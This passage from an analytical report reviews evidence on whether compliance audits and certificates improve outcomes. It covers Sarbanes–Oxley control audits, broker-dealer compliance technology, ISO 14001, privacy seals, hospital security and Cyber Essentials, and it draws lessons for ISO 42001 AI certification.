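| Opinion on controls | Companies | With a serious error | Share |
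|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 71 | 17 | 24% |
| Favourable | 929 | 33 | 3.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

An adverse opinion raises the chance of an error almost fivefold, while a favourable opinion lowers it only from 5% to 3.6%. Buyers of AI software see only the equivalent of the favourable opinion, since vendors don't advertise that they failed to get a certificate.

Cunningham thinks the control audit has even drawn attention away from the accounts. He says companies now design controls for "auditability rather than effectiveness", and audit teams have documented controls in hours they could have used for difficult accounting judgements. He also notes that between 2013 and 2022, only 8–26% of the control reports issued before a material restatement mentioned any of the accounting issues behind it. This is the problem of divided attention that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, with documentation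 as the measured task. The claim about audit hours rests on what practitioners say. If the effect were large, one would expect worse accounts, but most studies find either no change or some improvement.

Coates (2025), a former SEC official, defended the law at the same hearing. He described it as a disclosure law and said that control systems existed long before it. On this view, the law made companies report on controls they already needed, and the benefit is the information investors get. A 2009 study that the SEC cites gives some support for this. It found that when companies with known control problems later received a clean opinion, the return that shareholders demanded fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. For a company that raises money often, that could be worth far more than a $219,000 increase in audit fees.

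Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies and reached no conclusion on whether the law was worth its cost. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence that the law caused the improvement was weak. Later research has clarified the costs and suggests that the average benefit at small companies is smaller than it had appeared, but it hasn't settled whether the law was worth its cost at large ones.

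### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and can punish them. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors identified many faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts were wrong, and its fees went up.

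This is the best reason to think that the extra cost after 2010 brought some benefit. Auditors who expected nobody to look at their files had apparently given some clients undeserved favourable opinions. It is also compatible with the disappointing results at the $75 million line, because inspections can make opinions more truthful without making the accounts more accurate. And McCallen and colleagues averaged over 2004–2015, which includes years when auditors were less careful.

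Inspection can also weaken. The PCAOB has proposed dropping some of the quality-control standards it adopted for audit firms in 2024, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. One of these standards would have required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality-control systems.

### What exempt companies did with the savings

Several studies found that exempt companies mostly put the money and time they saved into the business. Lewis and White (2023) found that biotechnology start-ups put more into research and innovation after the 2012 law reduced their compliance costs. Dambra and Gustafson (2021) found that newly public companies covered by the same law invested more, and more efficiently, with the effect concentrated in innovative projects. In letters to the SEC, companies said they would hire scientists and run clinical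 trials, and one expected to move about $1 million into research in 2020.

The letters are the weakest part of this evidence because they came from companies asking for an exemption. The 2012 law relaxed several other requirements, including disclosures about executives' pay, so the missing attestation may not be the only cause of the extra investment.

Allen, Lewis-Western and Valentine (2022) studied the opposite change, when companies first had to obtain the attestation. They looked at young companies that were still raising capital and not yet profitable. Many were not small, and their average market value was $564 million. Compared with mature companies and exempt young ones, these companies spent less on research and development and produced fewer patents. Their patents led to less follow-on work and covered a narrower range of technologies. Mature companies were less likely to lose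 innovation and more likely to gain accuracy.

Allen gives two reasons. Young companies are short of cash, so they pay for compliance by cutting research. Formal approvals and central control also discourage quick experiments that often fail. The change in the type of patent supports the second reason, because it remained after the researchers controlled for each company's research spending.

Both reasons could apply to AI safety. A start-up that pays for a certificate may take the money from its testing budget, as in the earlier example of a single team. Looking for unknown faults in an AI system is also exploratory work, and engineers who need three signatures to try a new attack on their own model will try fewer attacks. But an effect of this size would require a rule as heavy as Section 404(b), and a bundled ISO 42001 certificate is much lighter.

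Few of the studies report that companies spent their savings on better controls. Some audit committee members told GAO that the exemption gave small companies more time to develop controls before they needed an attestation. But the SEC found that a quarter of exempt companies reported ineffective controls four years in a row, which suggests that many used the time for other things. Companies put their savings where they expected the highest return. An AI vendor that gets its certificate cheaply will probably do the same, so its safety testing will grow only if customers, regulators or its own managers already value it.

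An exempt company is not audited, whereas a vendor that uses compliance software is still audited but does the paperwork faster. Evidence on broker-dealers that bought compliance technology is closer to the vendor's situation.

### The 2026 proposal to exempt more companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit the attestation to companies with a float of at least $2 billion that have been public for at least five years. This would exempt about 1,600 companies, around 60% of those that now need one. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, relays a Financial Times report that audit firms could lose more than $400 million in fees. That is about $250,000 per newly exempt company, close to GAO's median.

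The SEC argues that the companies affected by its wider proposal make up only about 6% of the market's total float, and that analysts and big investors watch larger companies. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, replies that some of the affected companies are very large. GE Vernova, an energy company with a float of $144 billion and 75,000 employees, would qualify for the exemption because it separated from General Electric less than five years ago. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* also objects to the wider exemption, though the Center represents auditors, who would lose fees.

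Companies newly exempt under the proposal could keep the attestation voluntarily, but no more than about 7% of exempt companies obtained one between 2005 and 2011, and fewer than 6% did in 2024. Either most managers think the attestation isn't worth the money or, as the SEC acknowledges, part of the benefit goes to investors in general and managers don't count it.

### What applies to AI certificates

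The lesson about costs applies fairly directly to ISO 42001. If the price of an audit falls, auditors may have become more efficient or they may be looking less closely, and it's impossible to tell which from the price alone. For small public companies, the cost of the attestation fell when auditors looked less closely and rose again when regulators applied pressure, while the standard stayed the same. The work behind an ISO 42001 certificate can vary even more, because each firm sets its own risk criteria.

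The evidence on benefits is harder to apply to AI, which has no settled equivalent of a restatement. Accounting rules define what counts as an error, and a company that finds a material one must publish it. A vendor whose software ranks older applicants too low can choose among several measures of fairness, and no general rule makes it announce that last year's rankings were wrong. Without a public record of errors, nobody can work out, as Radu and Zanella did, how often a favourable opinion preceded a failure. Researchers have argued about Section 404 for two decades despite having a good measure of error, so a quick answer for AI certificates is unlikely.

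AI certificates also lack an inspector with the PCAOB's powers. Neither the accreditation bodies nor the accountants who do peer reviews can fine an auditor on behalf of the public. Sarbanes–Oxley limits the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, such as designing their financial systems. That rule addresses a conflict of interest similar to the one created when a compliance platform supplies both a client's evidence and its auditor.

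Executives also face personal risk under Section 906 of the law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for a chief executive or finance chief who wilfully certifies a false financial report. ISO 42001 requires a manager to approve the risk plan, but signing a careless one carries no comparable penalty. This difference may matter more than the audits. Cunningham cites research in which financial reporting improved with the officers' personal certifications but not with Section 404. He argues that this makes sense because the people who cheat are usually executives, not auditors.

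Selection is another obstacle. Section 404(b) is mandatory for companies above a size threshold, so researchers can compare companies just above and just below it. Firms choose whether to get ISO 42001 certification, and those that do may already have been more careful or more eager for sales. A future AI rule with a size threshold would allow the same kind of comparison if someone also collected data on failures.

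Automation could also change the kind of mistake audits need to catch. Allen warns that a fault in a manual control may affect a few transactions, while a fault in an automated one can spread across a large volume of data. Finance executives told GAO that auditors have to test new control software in its first year, which makes that year's audit more expensive. The same testing is worth paying for in bundled compliance, because one faulty check can supply evidence for three certificates.

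## What do firms do with compliance technology and the time it saves?

In 2014 American regulators made some stockbroking firms prove that their internal controls worked. The firms bought new computer systems, and customers then complained less often about the firms. This is the strongest evidence that spending on compliance can improve something the compliance rule didn't cover. But a rule forced these firms to spend the money, and there is much less evidence on what firms do with compliance time they save.

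RegTech is technology that firms buy or build to comply with regulation. Typical examples are software that digitises customer records, automates reports or flags possible money laundering. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *RegTech*, public financial institutions in the US spent nearly $10 billion on it in 2019, more than four times what they spent on auditing.

### The 2014 rule on brokers' controls

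Broker-dealers trade securities for themselves and for customers. About 5% of them, called carrying firms, hold their customers' money and securities, while the rest pass these assets to another firm. After several large Ponzi schemes and the collapse of MF Global, a carrying firm, the SEC amended its reporting rule. From 2014, managers of carrying firms had to state that they had controls to prevent or promptly detect breaches of certain financial rules, mainly those requiring a firm to hold enough safe capital and to keep customers' assets separate from its own. Firms also needed records showing that they complied at all times. Many had old in-house systems and struggled to explain to auditors how these produced a report.

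In *RegTech*, Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues compared how carrying firms and other brokers changed between 2010 and 2017. They controlled for fixed differences between firms and for anything that affected all brokers in a region in a given year. Firms almost never switch between the two types, so few could have avoided the rule the way some companies did under Sarbanes–Oxley, by staying below its $75 million threshold.

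| Outcome | Carrying firms after the rule, relative to other brokers |
|---|---|
| Installing core business software, among firms without it | 16 percentage points more likely |
| Number of servers | 19% higher |
| IT budget | 24% higher |
| Yearly profit as a share of the firm's earlier capital | 14 percentage points lower |
| Adding customer-relationship tools to the website | 11 percentage points more likely each year |
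| Receiving any customer complaint | 4.4 percentage points less likely each year |
| Receiving any customer report of misconduct | 3.6 percentage points less likely each year |

The core software, enterprise resource planning, combines a firm's accounts, reporting, operations and staff records in one system. Profit fell by about a third of what the average broker earned before the rule. About 21% of carrying firms received a complaint in an average year, so complaints fell by roughly a fifth.

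The most obvious objection to comparing carrying firms with other brokers is that carrying firms are much larger, averaging about 1,500 employees against 140. The results held when the researchers matched firms of similar size and business, when they let larger firms follow their own trend, and when they dropped brokers that belonged to banks.

Automation didn't let these firms shrink their workforce. They gave a larger share of jobs to people with data and software skills, while the share in traditional compliance roles didn't clearly change.

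### Why complaints fell

The most common complaints concern unsuitable investment advice, misrepresentation and unauthorised activity, none of which the 2014 rule covers. Charoenwong and colleagues attribute the improvement to several departments being able to use the same data at once. For example, the customer records that the finance team needs for its capital calculation are also available to the manager who supervises the brokers. Once a firm has accurate records in one place, it can add software that links a broker's emails to trades and customers' portfolios. A supervisor can then spot a broker who trades too often in an elderly client's account before the client complains.

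As in the earlier formula for the cost of certificates, a firm pays once for shared work. Suppose the core system costs 100, and a supervision tool that depends on it costs another 20 and would save the firm 30 by reducing complaints. Without the rule, the firm buys neither, because it would spend 120 to save 30. Once the rule requires the core system, the firm can save 30 by spending another 20, so it buys the tool, and the rule's net cost falls from 100 to 90.

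Several results support this explanation. Carrying firms also adopted more software for managing communications, but no more for payroll and job applications, which have little to do with supervising brokers. Stricter policing is another possible explanation, but at firms that serve ordinary investors, complaints from customers fell while those filed by regulators did not. Complaints that mention forgery, fraud or theft, which are most likely to interest an auditor, didn't change either. When the pandemic sent brokers home in 2020, firms with better technology were less likely to receive complaints.

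The core software can't account for the whole drop in complaints. Almost 60% of carrying firms lacked it before the rule, and 22% of those had installed it by 2017, or about 13% of all carrying firms. Even if those firms had started with the average complaint rate and the software had ended all their complaints, the overall rate would have fallen by less than 3 points, while the actual drop was 4.4. Servers, customer tools and new staff may explain the rest. Charoenwong and colleagues also concede that regulators' and auditors' attention is hard to measure and may have played some part.

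### What it cost small firms

The largest tenth of brokers by headcount showed no clear change in IT budgets or profits after the rule. Among the others, carrying firms' IT budgets rose by 29% and their profits as a share of capital fell by 21 percentage points. Firms with outdated technology lost more than firms with good technology.

For these smaller firms, the extra IT spending was more than ten times the damages they avoided through fewer complaints. The calculation leaves out the value of a better reputation, and customers may have gained from better service in ways that complaint data don't capture. Still, the drop in complaints was a by-product that recovered a little of the cost, and no small broker would have bought these systems for that alone.

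The rule also helped large firms grow. In 2014, large brokers with good technology became about twice as likely to buy another firm. Employees moved more often from other brokers to carrying firms, and the number of carrying firms per county fell by about 7% in the counties where they employed the most people. Charoenwong and colleagues don't judge whether this hurt customers. Firms may charge more when they have fewer competitors, but the surviving firms were the ones best able to supervise their staff.

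### Time taken from security work

Security teams argue, contrary to the brokers' experience, that compliance takes time away from protection and that simpler rules would give it back. In August 2023 the US Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates the White House's cybersecurity policy, asked companies and other organisations about overlapping rules. It received 86 responses from bodies representing more than 15,000 businesses, states and other organisations.

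ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) reports that many respondents thought compliance spending took resources away from security programmes. Some said that complying with several sets of rules for the same risk had reduced their security spending overall. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, wrote that many security chiefs in finance spend 30% to more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance.

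These opinions come from organisations that want lighter rules, and ONCD is careful not to endorse them. The time figure is also hard to interpret, because a security chief who repairs a faulty access control before an audit is doing both compliance and security work. Only duplicated work, such as describing the same control to a third regulator in a different format, is clearly wasted.

ONCD discusses two remedies. Harmonisation gives several regulators one set of requirements, for example on which kinds of second login step are acceptable. Under reciprocity, one regulator accepts another's finding that a company has met the requirement. Bundled certificates save time much as harmonisation does, since one control serves several standards. Reciprocity goes further, because the second regulator doesn't examine the control and so accepts any mistake the first one made.

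Most respondents in the communications industry wanted regulators to build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide similar in form to its AI framework. One respondent, Verizon, pointed out that using the framework guarantees no particular level of security, because some companies run sophisticated security programmes with it while others barely apply it. A shared set of AI controls has the same limitation.

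GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026) reports similar complaints from a panel of seven industry representatives. One asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?" Several said small organisations suffer most because they lack compliance staff. The panel also named benefits of government involvement, such as free risk assessments and guidance. Participants found the rules' overall impact hard to estimate.

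GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a July report with the same title, gives a better idea of the overlap. It counts 117 federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements from 37 agencies. Of these regulations, 80 require companies to report information to the government.

| What companies must report | Regulations that require it |
|---|---|
| Security incidents | 48 |
| Security plans or other technical information | 52 |
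| Reviews, audits or assessments | 25 |

Some regulations appear in more than one row. The count shows where duplication could occur, but no company faces all 117, and GAO didn't measure the hours involved. Reviews and audits, which certificates resemble most, are the smallest category. Many of the strongest complaints are about reporting security incidents, which reusing audit evidence wouldn't help with. One of the March panellists, for example, already had to report an incident to a regulator within an hour, and expected a new law to require another report within 72 hours.

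Later progress has been slow. An interagency forum that informally explored ways to harmonise the rules has been inactive since late 2024. The White House issued a new cyber strategy in March 2026 that promises simpler regulation, but it had not released an implementation plan by July. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the aim is for rules to stop being a "compliance checklist", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

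BSA (2026), which represents software companies, says harmonisation would let companies invest more in innovation and in making secure products. But neither ONCD nor GAO has measured what companies did with the time they saved when a rule became simpler. CU Times (2026) reports that GAO's panellists asked for metrics to evaluate whether cybersecurity mandates work.

Public companies seem to have put most of the money they saved through exemptions from Sarbanes–Oxley into research and growth. Security teams may use saved time better, because a security chief who stops writing duplicate reports is still responsible for security. If someone in that job works 50 hours a week, spends 20 of them on compliance and saves half of that, the 10 hours will probably go to other security work, at least at first. Over a few years, though, the company may decide that it needs a smaller security team, or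 give the team the next set of rules to deal with. A useful study would record how teams divide their hours before and after compliance is simplified, and compare them with teams that the change didn't affect.

### Rules written into software

Compliance software can also change what a firm thinks the law requires. The law professor Kenneth Bamberger argued this in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010). Caroline Bradley explains in her Jotwell review that regulators often choose broad principles so that firms will use judgement, but a programmer has to turn each principle into a definite rule. The program then applies one reading of the law, which the firm's managers may not fully understand and regulators can't see. Bamberger recommends more transparency, better technical skills among regulators and more room for human judgement.

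As with access reviews, software can confirm that someone has completed an AI impact assessment, but not that the assessment is any good. If the platform shows the requirement as met anyway, staff may reasonably believe it. The belief that completing an assessment is enough spreads further when thousands of firms buy the same platform.

Ari Waldman, also a law professor, found something similar in privacy. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman 2020) draws on interviews with engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, as well as product demonstrations and industry documents, to argue that checklists, templates and paper trails often replace real protection. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Of 13 privacy compliance professionals, 11 agreed with a colleague who said they document everything to have a log "when someone comes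 after us".

Some of the people Waldman interviewed also said that companies tend to consider the risk to themselves instead of the risk to customers. European data protection law concerns harm to individuals, but company risk programmes often measure the chance of a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity. An AI vendor could do the same. Age bias that no applicant can detect is a serious risk to applicants but a small one to the vendor, so a vendor that ranked risks this way would put it near the bottom of the list.

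In ProMarket's *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, Waldman reports that an industry association listed 51 companies selling privacy software in 2017 and 192 a year later. Almost 72% of the sellers at some point present their product as achieving compliance with European data protection law in general, yet most products were designed to meet only two or three of its requirements. They handle the parts that are easy to program, such as finding and categorising personal data. One company with 13 employees, none of them lawyers, claimed that its product made it easy to comply with any data law.

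Waldman concedes that many privacy staff work hard to protect customers, that formal structures help when companies take them seriously, and that outside software can give start-ups abilities they lack. His evidence comes from interviews and marketing material, which show how compliance can become empty but not how often it does. Charoenwong and colleagues have the advantage of measuring what happened to customers.

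The two findings are compatible. To comply with the 2014 rule, a broker needed an accurate, current figure for its capital and a reliable record of which assets belonged to customers. It couldn't get these from a template, so it had to build a working system, which other departments could then use. Much of privacy law requires notices, assessments and records of decisions, which a firm can produce without changing how it handles data. Compliance technology seems most likely to bring wider benefits when a firm can't comply without good data.

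### Which security systems also help with AI safety

Nobody has done an equivalent of the broker study on AI vendors, but the same mechanism could apply to them, because some systems that a firm buys for a security certificate can also support safety work on its AI.

| Security system | Possible use in AI safety | What the firm still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Limiting who can change a model, its training data or its filters | A way to judge whether an authorised change is safe |
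| Inventory of systems | Finding where AI is in use | A list of models, versions and datasets |
| Central log storage | Keeping the AI system's inputs and answers | Software to record them and people to review them |
| Approval before release | Stopping a release that fails a safety test | The test and a pass mark |
| Incident response | Correcting harmful behaviour quickly | A definition of harmful behaviour and a way for outsiders to report it |

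Access control is the easiest compliance tool to reuse. The login checks that protect customer data also protect a model from theft or tampering, at little extra cost. Log storage needs more work, because the firm has to start recording what users ask the AI system and how it answers. Those records may contain personal data, so keeping them creates a new privacy problem.

A firm would do further safety work if it expects to gain more than the work costs. Suppose, as in the broker example, that it has already spent 100 on central log storage. Software that flags strange answers from its AI costs another 20 and saves 30 in complaints and repairs, so the firm buys it. If a proper test for age bias in software for ranking job applicants costs 180 and the firm expects to gain 50, it won't run the test. The logs may have cut the cost of the test from 200 by supplying past applications, but most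 of the work remains.

Brokers could also see the gain more easily, because customers' complaints appear on a public website, BrokerCheck, and often lead to payments. Rejected job applicants rarely give an AI vendor that kind of feedback, so the vendor saves little money by supervising its software better.

Brokers benefited because the rule made them buy systems they didn't have. But a firm that adds ISO 42001 to ISO 27001 already owns its login system and log storage, and could have used them for AI safety without a new certificate. The certificate creates a new opportunity only if it makes the firm build something, such as logs of what its AI does. If the firm relies on a careless control mapping in which login records are enough, its safety team gets nothing new to work with. A buyer can check whether the firm keeps logs of its AI by asking to see what the system answered on a particular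 day last month.

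## Do certified firms perform better than uncertified ones?

Research on older certificates is mixed. Studies disagree on whether facilities with ISO 14001, the environmental standard, pollute less than others. Websites with the best-known privacy seal of the 2000s were less trustworthy than those without it, but British organisations with a basic cybersecurity certificate make far fewer insurance claims. ISO 42001 is too new for a long comparison, but the older certificates are similar enough to suggest when certified firms perform better.

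### Who gets a certificate

Firms choose whether to get certified, so simply comparing certified firms with uncertified ones can mislead in either direction. Suppose 500 firms are careful and 500 are careless, and each year 4% of the careful firms and 12% of the careless ones have a serious incident. A quarter of all the firms get a certificate, which has no effect on incidents.

| Who gets certified | Incident rate, certified | Incident rate, uncertified |
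|---|---|---|
| 200 careful and 50 careless firms | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 50 careful and 200 careless firms | 10.4% | 7.2% |

Careful firms may be more eager to get certified because they already do the work and want credit for it. In that case, a certificate that has no effect seems to prevent about a third of incidents. The same certificate seems to do harm if careless firms are more eager to get it, which may happen because customers doubt them.

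Comparing certified and uncertified firms can hide a real benefit in the same way. If careless firms are keener to get certified and the certificate prevents a quarter of incidents among its holders, their incident rate falls from 10.4% to 7.8%, which is still higher than the 7.2% among uncertified firms.

A buyer choosing between vendors may only need to know whether certified firms are safer. A manager who hopes the certificate will improve the firm, or a government considering making it compulsory, needs to know what the certificate itself changes, which is much harder to establish.

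### ISO 14001 and pollution

Of the older standards that have been studied extensively, ISO 14001 is the most similar to ISO 42001. Both let each organisation set its own goals, and ISO 14001 doesn't require a facility to pollute less than the law allows.

Yin and Schmeidler (2008), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, list ten earlier studies. Four compared certified facilities with facilities that had an uncertified environmental management system or none. Two of these found that certification improved environmental performance, and two reached the opposite conclusion. The other six compared certified facilities only with those that had an uncertified system. Two found that certified facilities improved more, and four found that certification added little. Because both groups in these six studies had a system,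 they differed mainly in the outside audit and the certificate.

A 2011 comparison of facilities suggests why the averages vary so much. Overall, certified and uncertified facilities did not differ significantly in environmental performance. But certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, while those that had implemented it badly did about the same.

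Researchers call it symbolic implementation when a firm holds a certificate without using the certified practices in daily work, and substantive implementation when it uses them consistently. An average across certified facilities can hide the improvement at the few that implement substantively. If 30% of certified facilities cut their pollution by 20% and the rest change nothing, the average cut is 6%, which a small study could miss. The substantive implementers may also have been cleaner to begin with, so the 2011 result doesn't prove that good implementation causes the improvement.

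Yin and Schmeidler surveyed American facilities with ISO 14001 certificates. Facilities that had built the standard into their daily operations were more likely to report better environmental performance and to give the certificate some of the credit. The same was true of facilities that had added specific performance goals and measured their progress. These are the facilities' own reports, and a manager who is proud of the system will probably rate both the effort and the result highly.

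The finding about goals is still useful. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants could write a maximum gap in ranking between older and younger applicants into its own ISO 42001 criteria, and its auditor could then check the firm against that number.

In a 2003 study of ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001, the management scholar Olivier Boiral distinguished three groups. "Ceremonial integrators" implemented the standard symbolically, changing their work as little as possible. "Quality enthusiasts" believed in the standard and applied it, while others thought that adopting it had been a mistake and resisted. All three groups agreed that outside recognition was an important reason for getting the certificate. A firm that wants a certificate for sales, as Aventra apparently did, may therefore still use it well.

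Boiral's 2007 study of ISO 14001 found a similar split. In some organisations, managers did little with the standard once it was in place, few employees took part and nobody seriously questioned existing practices. In others, employees and production managers applied it and changed how they worked. Yin and Schmeidler, who summarise both studies, argue that treating all certificates as equivalent may explain the contradictory results.

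### Firms with two management systems

The closest evidence on bundling comes from facilities that combine quality and environmental management systems. Ferrón Vílchez and Darnall (2014), in *Two are Better Than One*, used an OECD survey of 2,619 manufacturing facilities in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Norway and the United States. Facilities with both systems were more likely to report good business performance than those with one or neither.

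They offer two explanations. First, a facility that runs one system learns routines that the other also needs, such as ranking problems by importance, training staff and monitoring progress. These shared routines should also make a second system cost less, as Darnall and Edwards's earlier work on adoption costs suggests. Second, the two systems have different goals, so they help a facility find different problems. A factory that manages only quality may overlook the money it loses by wasting materials.

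However, a factory that performs better as a business isn't necessarily cleaner. The survey went to the people responsible for each facility's environmental work, who have some interest in showing that the systems they run are valuable. Some of the systems were uncertified. More profitable facilities can also afford two systems more easily. Ferrón Vílchez and Darnall tried to correct for this by modelling which facilities would adopt each system, but the correction depends on the model being accurate.

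The idea that different goals uncover different problems suggests that ISO 42001 adds most when it makes a firm look at something its security system doesn't cover, such as which applicants its software ranks lowest.

### Customers who check

Some certified firms implement a standard properly and others only on paper. Christmann and Taylor (2006) studied 172 suppliers in China with ISO 9000 certificates. How thoroughly a supplier implemented the standard depended on how much its customers cared about it, how closely they monitored the supplier and what penalties the supplier expected if they found a problem.

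The study compares suppliers at one point in time, and demanding customers may choose suppliers that were already thorough. But the result fits Burnat and Davidson's model of AI vendors, in which a buyer that monitors more gets more safety work.

Software buyers often monitor very little. In the Danish interviews by Asadi and colleagues, one participant described a company with SOC 2 that said it followed secure coding best practices, "but then you have to trust that they actually do it".

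### Privacy seals for websites

Website seals are a clear example of certificates attracting the wrong firms. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, an arm of the Better Business Bureau, issued the two best-known privacy seals in the United States. Sites displayed them on registration and payment pages to reassure visitors.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

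| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal. The result held after adjusting for a site's popularity and type. It also held among sites with downloads or email forms, which had more ways to fail the tests.

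The share of TRUSTe-certified sites that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed that each had always behaved as it did when he collected the data. On that assumption, reputable companies built the seal's reputation and worse ones joined later to benefit from it.

TRUSTe had little incentive to be strict, because the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. According to Edelman, it had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

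TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusions when an early version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right if bad sites were keener to apply, because TRUSTe could have improved each of them and still ended up with members that were worse than average. SiteAdvisor also tested for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified privacy policies. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, but few users would have known that the seal didn't cover this.

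BBBOnLine checked applicants more closely, and they also had to join a local bureau and meet its requirements. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, but that difference could be due to chance. Among sites with downloads or email forms, Edelman's statistical table shows BBBOnLine's members doing slightly worse than others, although his text says the good result holds there too. The evidence that the stricter seal worked is therefore weak.

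The stricter seal also failed commercially. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued 631 certificates in all and then closed its privacy programme to new applicants. A certifier that checks carefully takes longer and costs more to run, and firms that only want a logo have no reason to wait.

### Security tools in hospitals

Security offers a better test than privacy seals because a data breach is a fairly clear failure, and American hospitals must disclose many of theirs. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and recorded 938 breaches. They studied security technology instead of certificates, counting how many kinds of tools, such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection, each hospital used.

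On average, hospitals with more tools had more breaches. Angst and colleagues then used a statistical method to group hospitals by how their breach risk changed over time. In one group, hospitals with more tools had a breach risk that kept rising. In the other, the risk levelled off after 2006 but did not fall. They interpret the group with rising risk as symbolic adopters, which bought technology without working it into their routines. This group contained more hospitals that were small, old, for-profit or part of a small chain.

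Angst and colleagues did not observe how the hospitals used their tools, though. They inferred the groups from the pattern of breaches, so their conclusion that symbolic adopters have more breaches is partly circular. Most of the groups' traits matched their predictions, which gives the labels some support, but they had expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters and found the opposite.

They also counted a breach at a hospital chain as a breach at every hospital in the chain. This gave them 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while an earlier study that didn't count this way found 234. The group with rising risk can include at most about one hospital in eighteen, because in the model its yearly risk of a breach is about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's by 2013, but only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year.

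Levin (2006), cited by Angst and colleagues, found that hospitals facing active inspections and enforcement by an accreditation body were more likely to put quality programmes into real use. This supports Christmann and Taylor's point about monitoring more directly than the breach study does, because it doesn't infer from outcomes which hospitals had adopted programmes only symbolically.

Hospitals with more tools may have had more breaches partly because organisations buy protection after an attack or when they expect one. Angst and colleagues checked the timing by comparing tools in one year with breaches in later years, and the results hardly changed. But a hospital with more patient data could attract more attacks every year, which this check would not reveal.

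A study of Israeli firms deals with the problem more convincingly. It uses firms' answers to questions about a cybersecurity directive to find differences in protection that earlier attacks did not cause, and it adjusts for traits that make some firms more attractive targets. It finds that firms that adopted more security controls were less likely to suffer a breach. This shows that the controls behind a certificate can work if the firm really operates them, but not that certificates themselves work.

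Research on ISO 27001 itself mostly measures outcomes other than breaches. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 public announcements and found that firms' share prices rose more than the general market would explain. Investors evidently valued the certificate. They may have expected fewer breaches, or more contracts for the firm, which would raise its value even if its security stayed the same.

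### A certificate for five technical controls

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed studies of security measures and found that two most consistently came out best. Reducing the number of systems that attackers can reach from the internet was the most effective, followed by installing security updates quickly.

The British government launched the Cyber Essentials certificate in 2014 to protect organisations from common, unsophisticated attacks. Holders must have five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. ISO 27001 instead lets a firm choose its controls based on its own risk assessment.

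Cyber Essentials has two levels, and both certificates last one year. For the basic level, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. About 31,300 organisations held the basic certificate in February 2024, and 9,905 of them also had Plus.

The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) collects much of the evidence on results, and the rest comes from the scheme's backers.

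| Evidence | Result | Source of the figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical test of vulnerabilities, 2015 | 99% of those reachable from the internet mitigated | University researchers | A network without the controls |
| Insurance claims | 92% fewer (80% fewer in 2022 data) | Provider of the insurance bundled with the certificate, for the 92% | Organisations without the certificate |
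| Incidents at St James's Place | About 80% fewer | The company | Its own earlier record |
| Survey of 606 current and former holders | 82% confident that the controls protect them | Pye Tait Consulting | 516 organisations that never had the certificate |

The technical test shows that the controls can stop common attacks. But the network without the controls had every vulnerability open, and few real organisations are that exposed, so an average firm would gain less.

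The insurance figure is the most widely quoted, and in 2024 Feryal Clark, the UK government's cybersecurity minister, cited it as proof that the scheme works. According to Anne W (2024), head of industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre, the data come from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate. An insurer has good records of claims and loses money if it misjudges risk, so this is better evidence than a survey. But the figure still compares organisations that chose the certificate with organisations that didn't.

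That choice could, in theory, explain the whole gap. Suppose 1% of careful organisations and 14% of careless ones make a claim each year. If every certified organisation is careful and only a tenth of the others are, certified organisations will make 92% fewer claims even if the certificate does nothing. Those assumptions are extreme, so the certificate probably does prevent some claims, but the 92% figure doesn't show how many.

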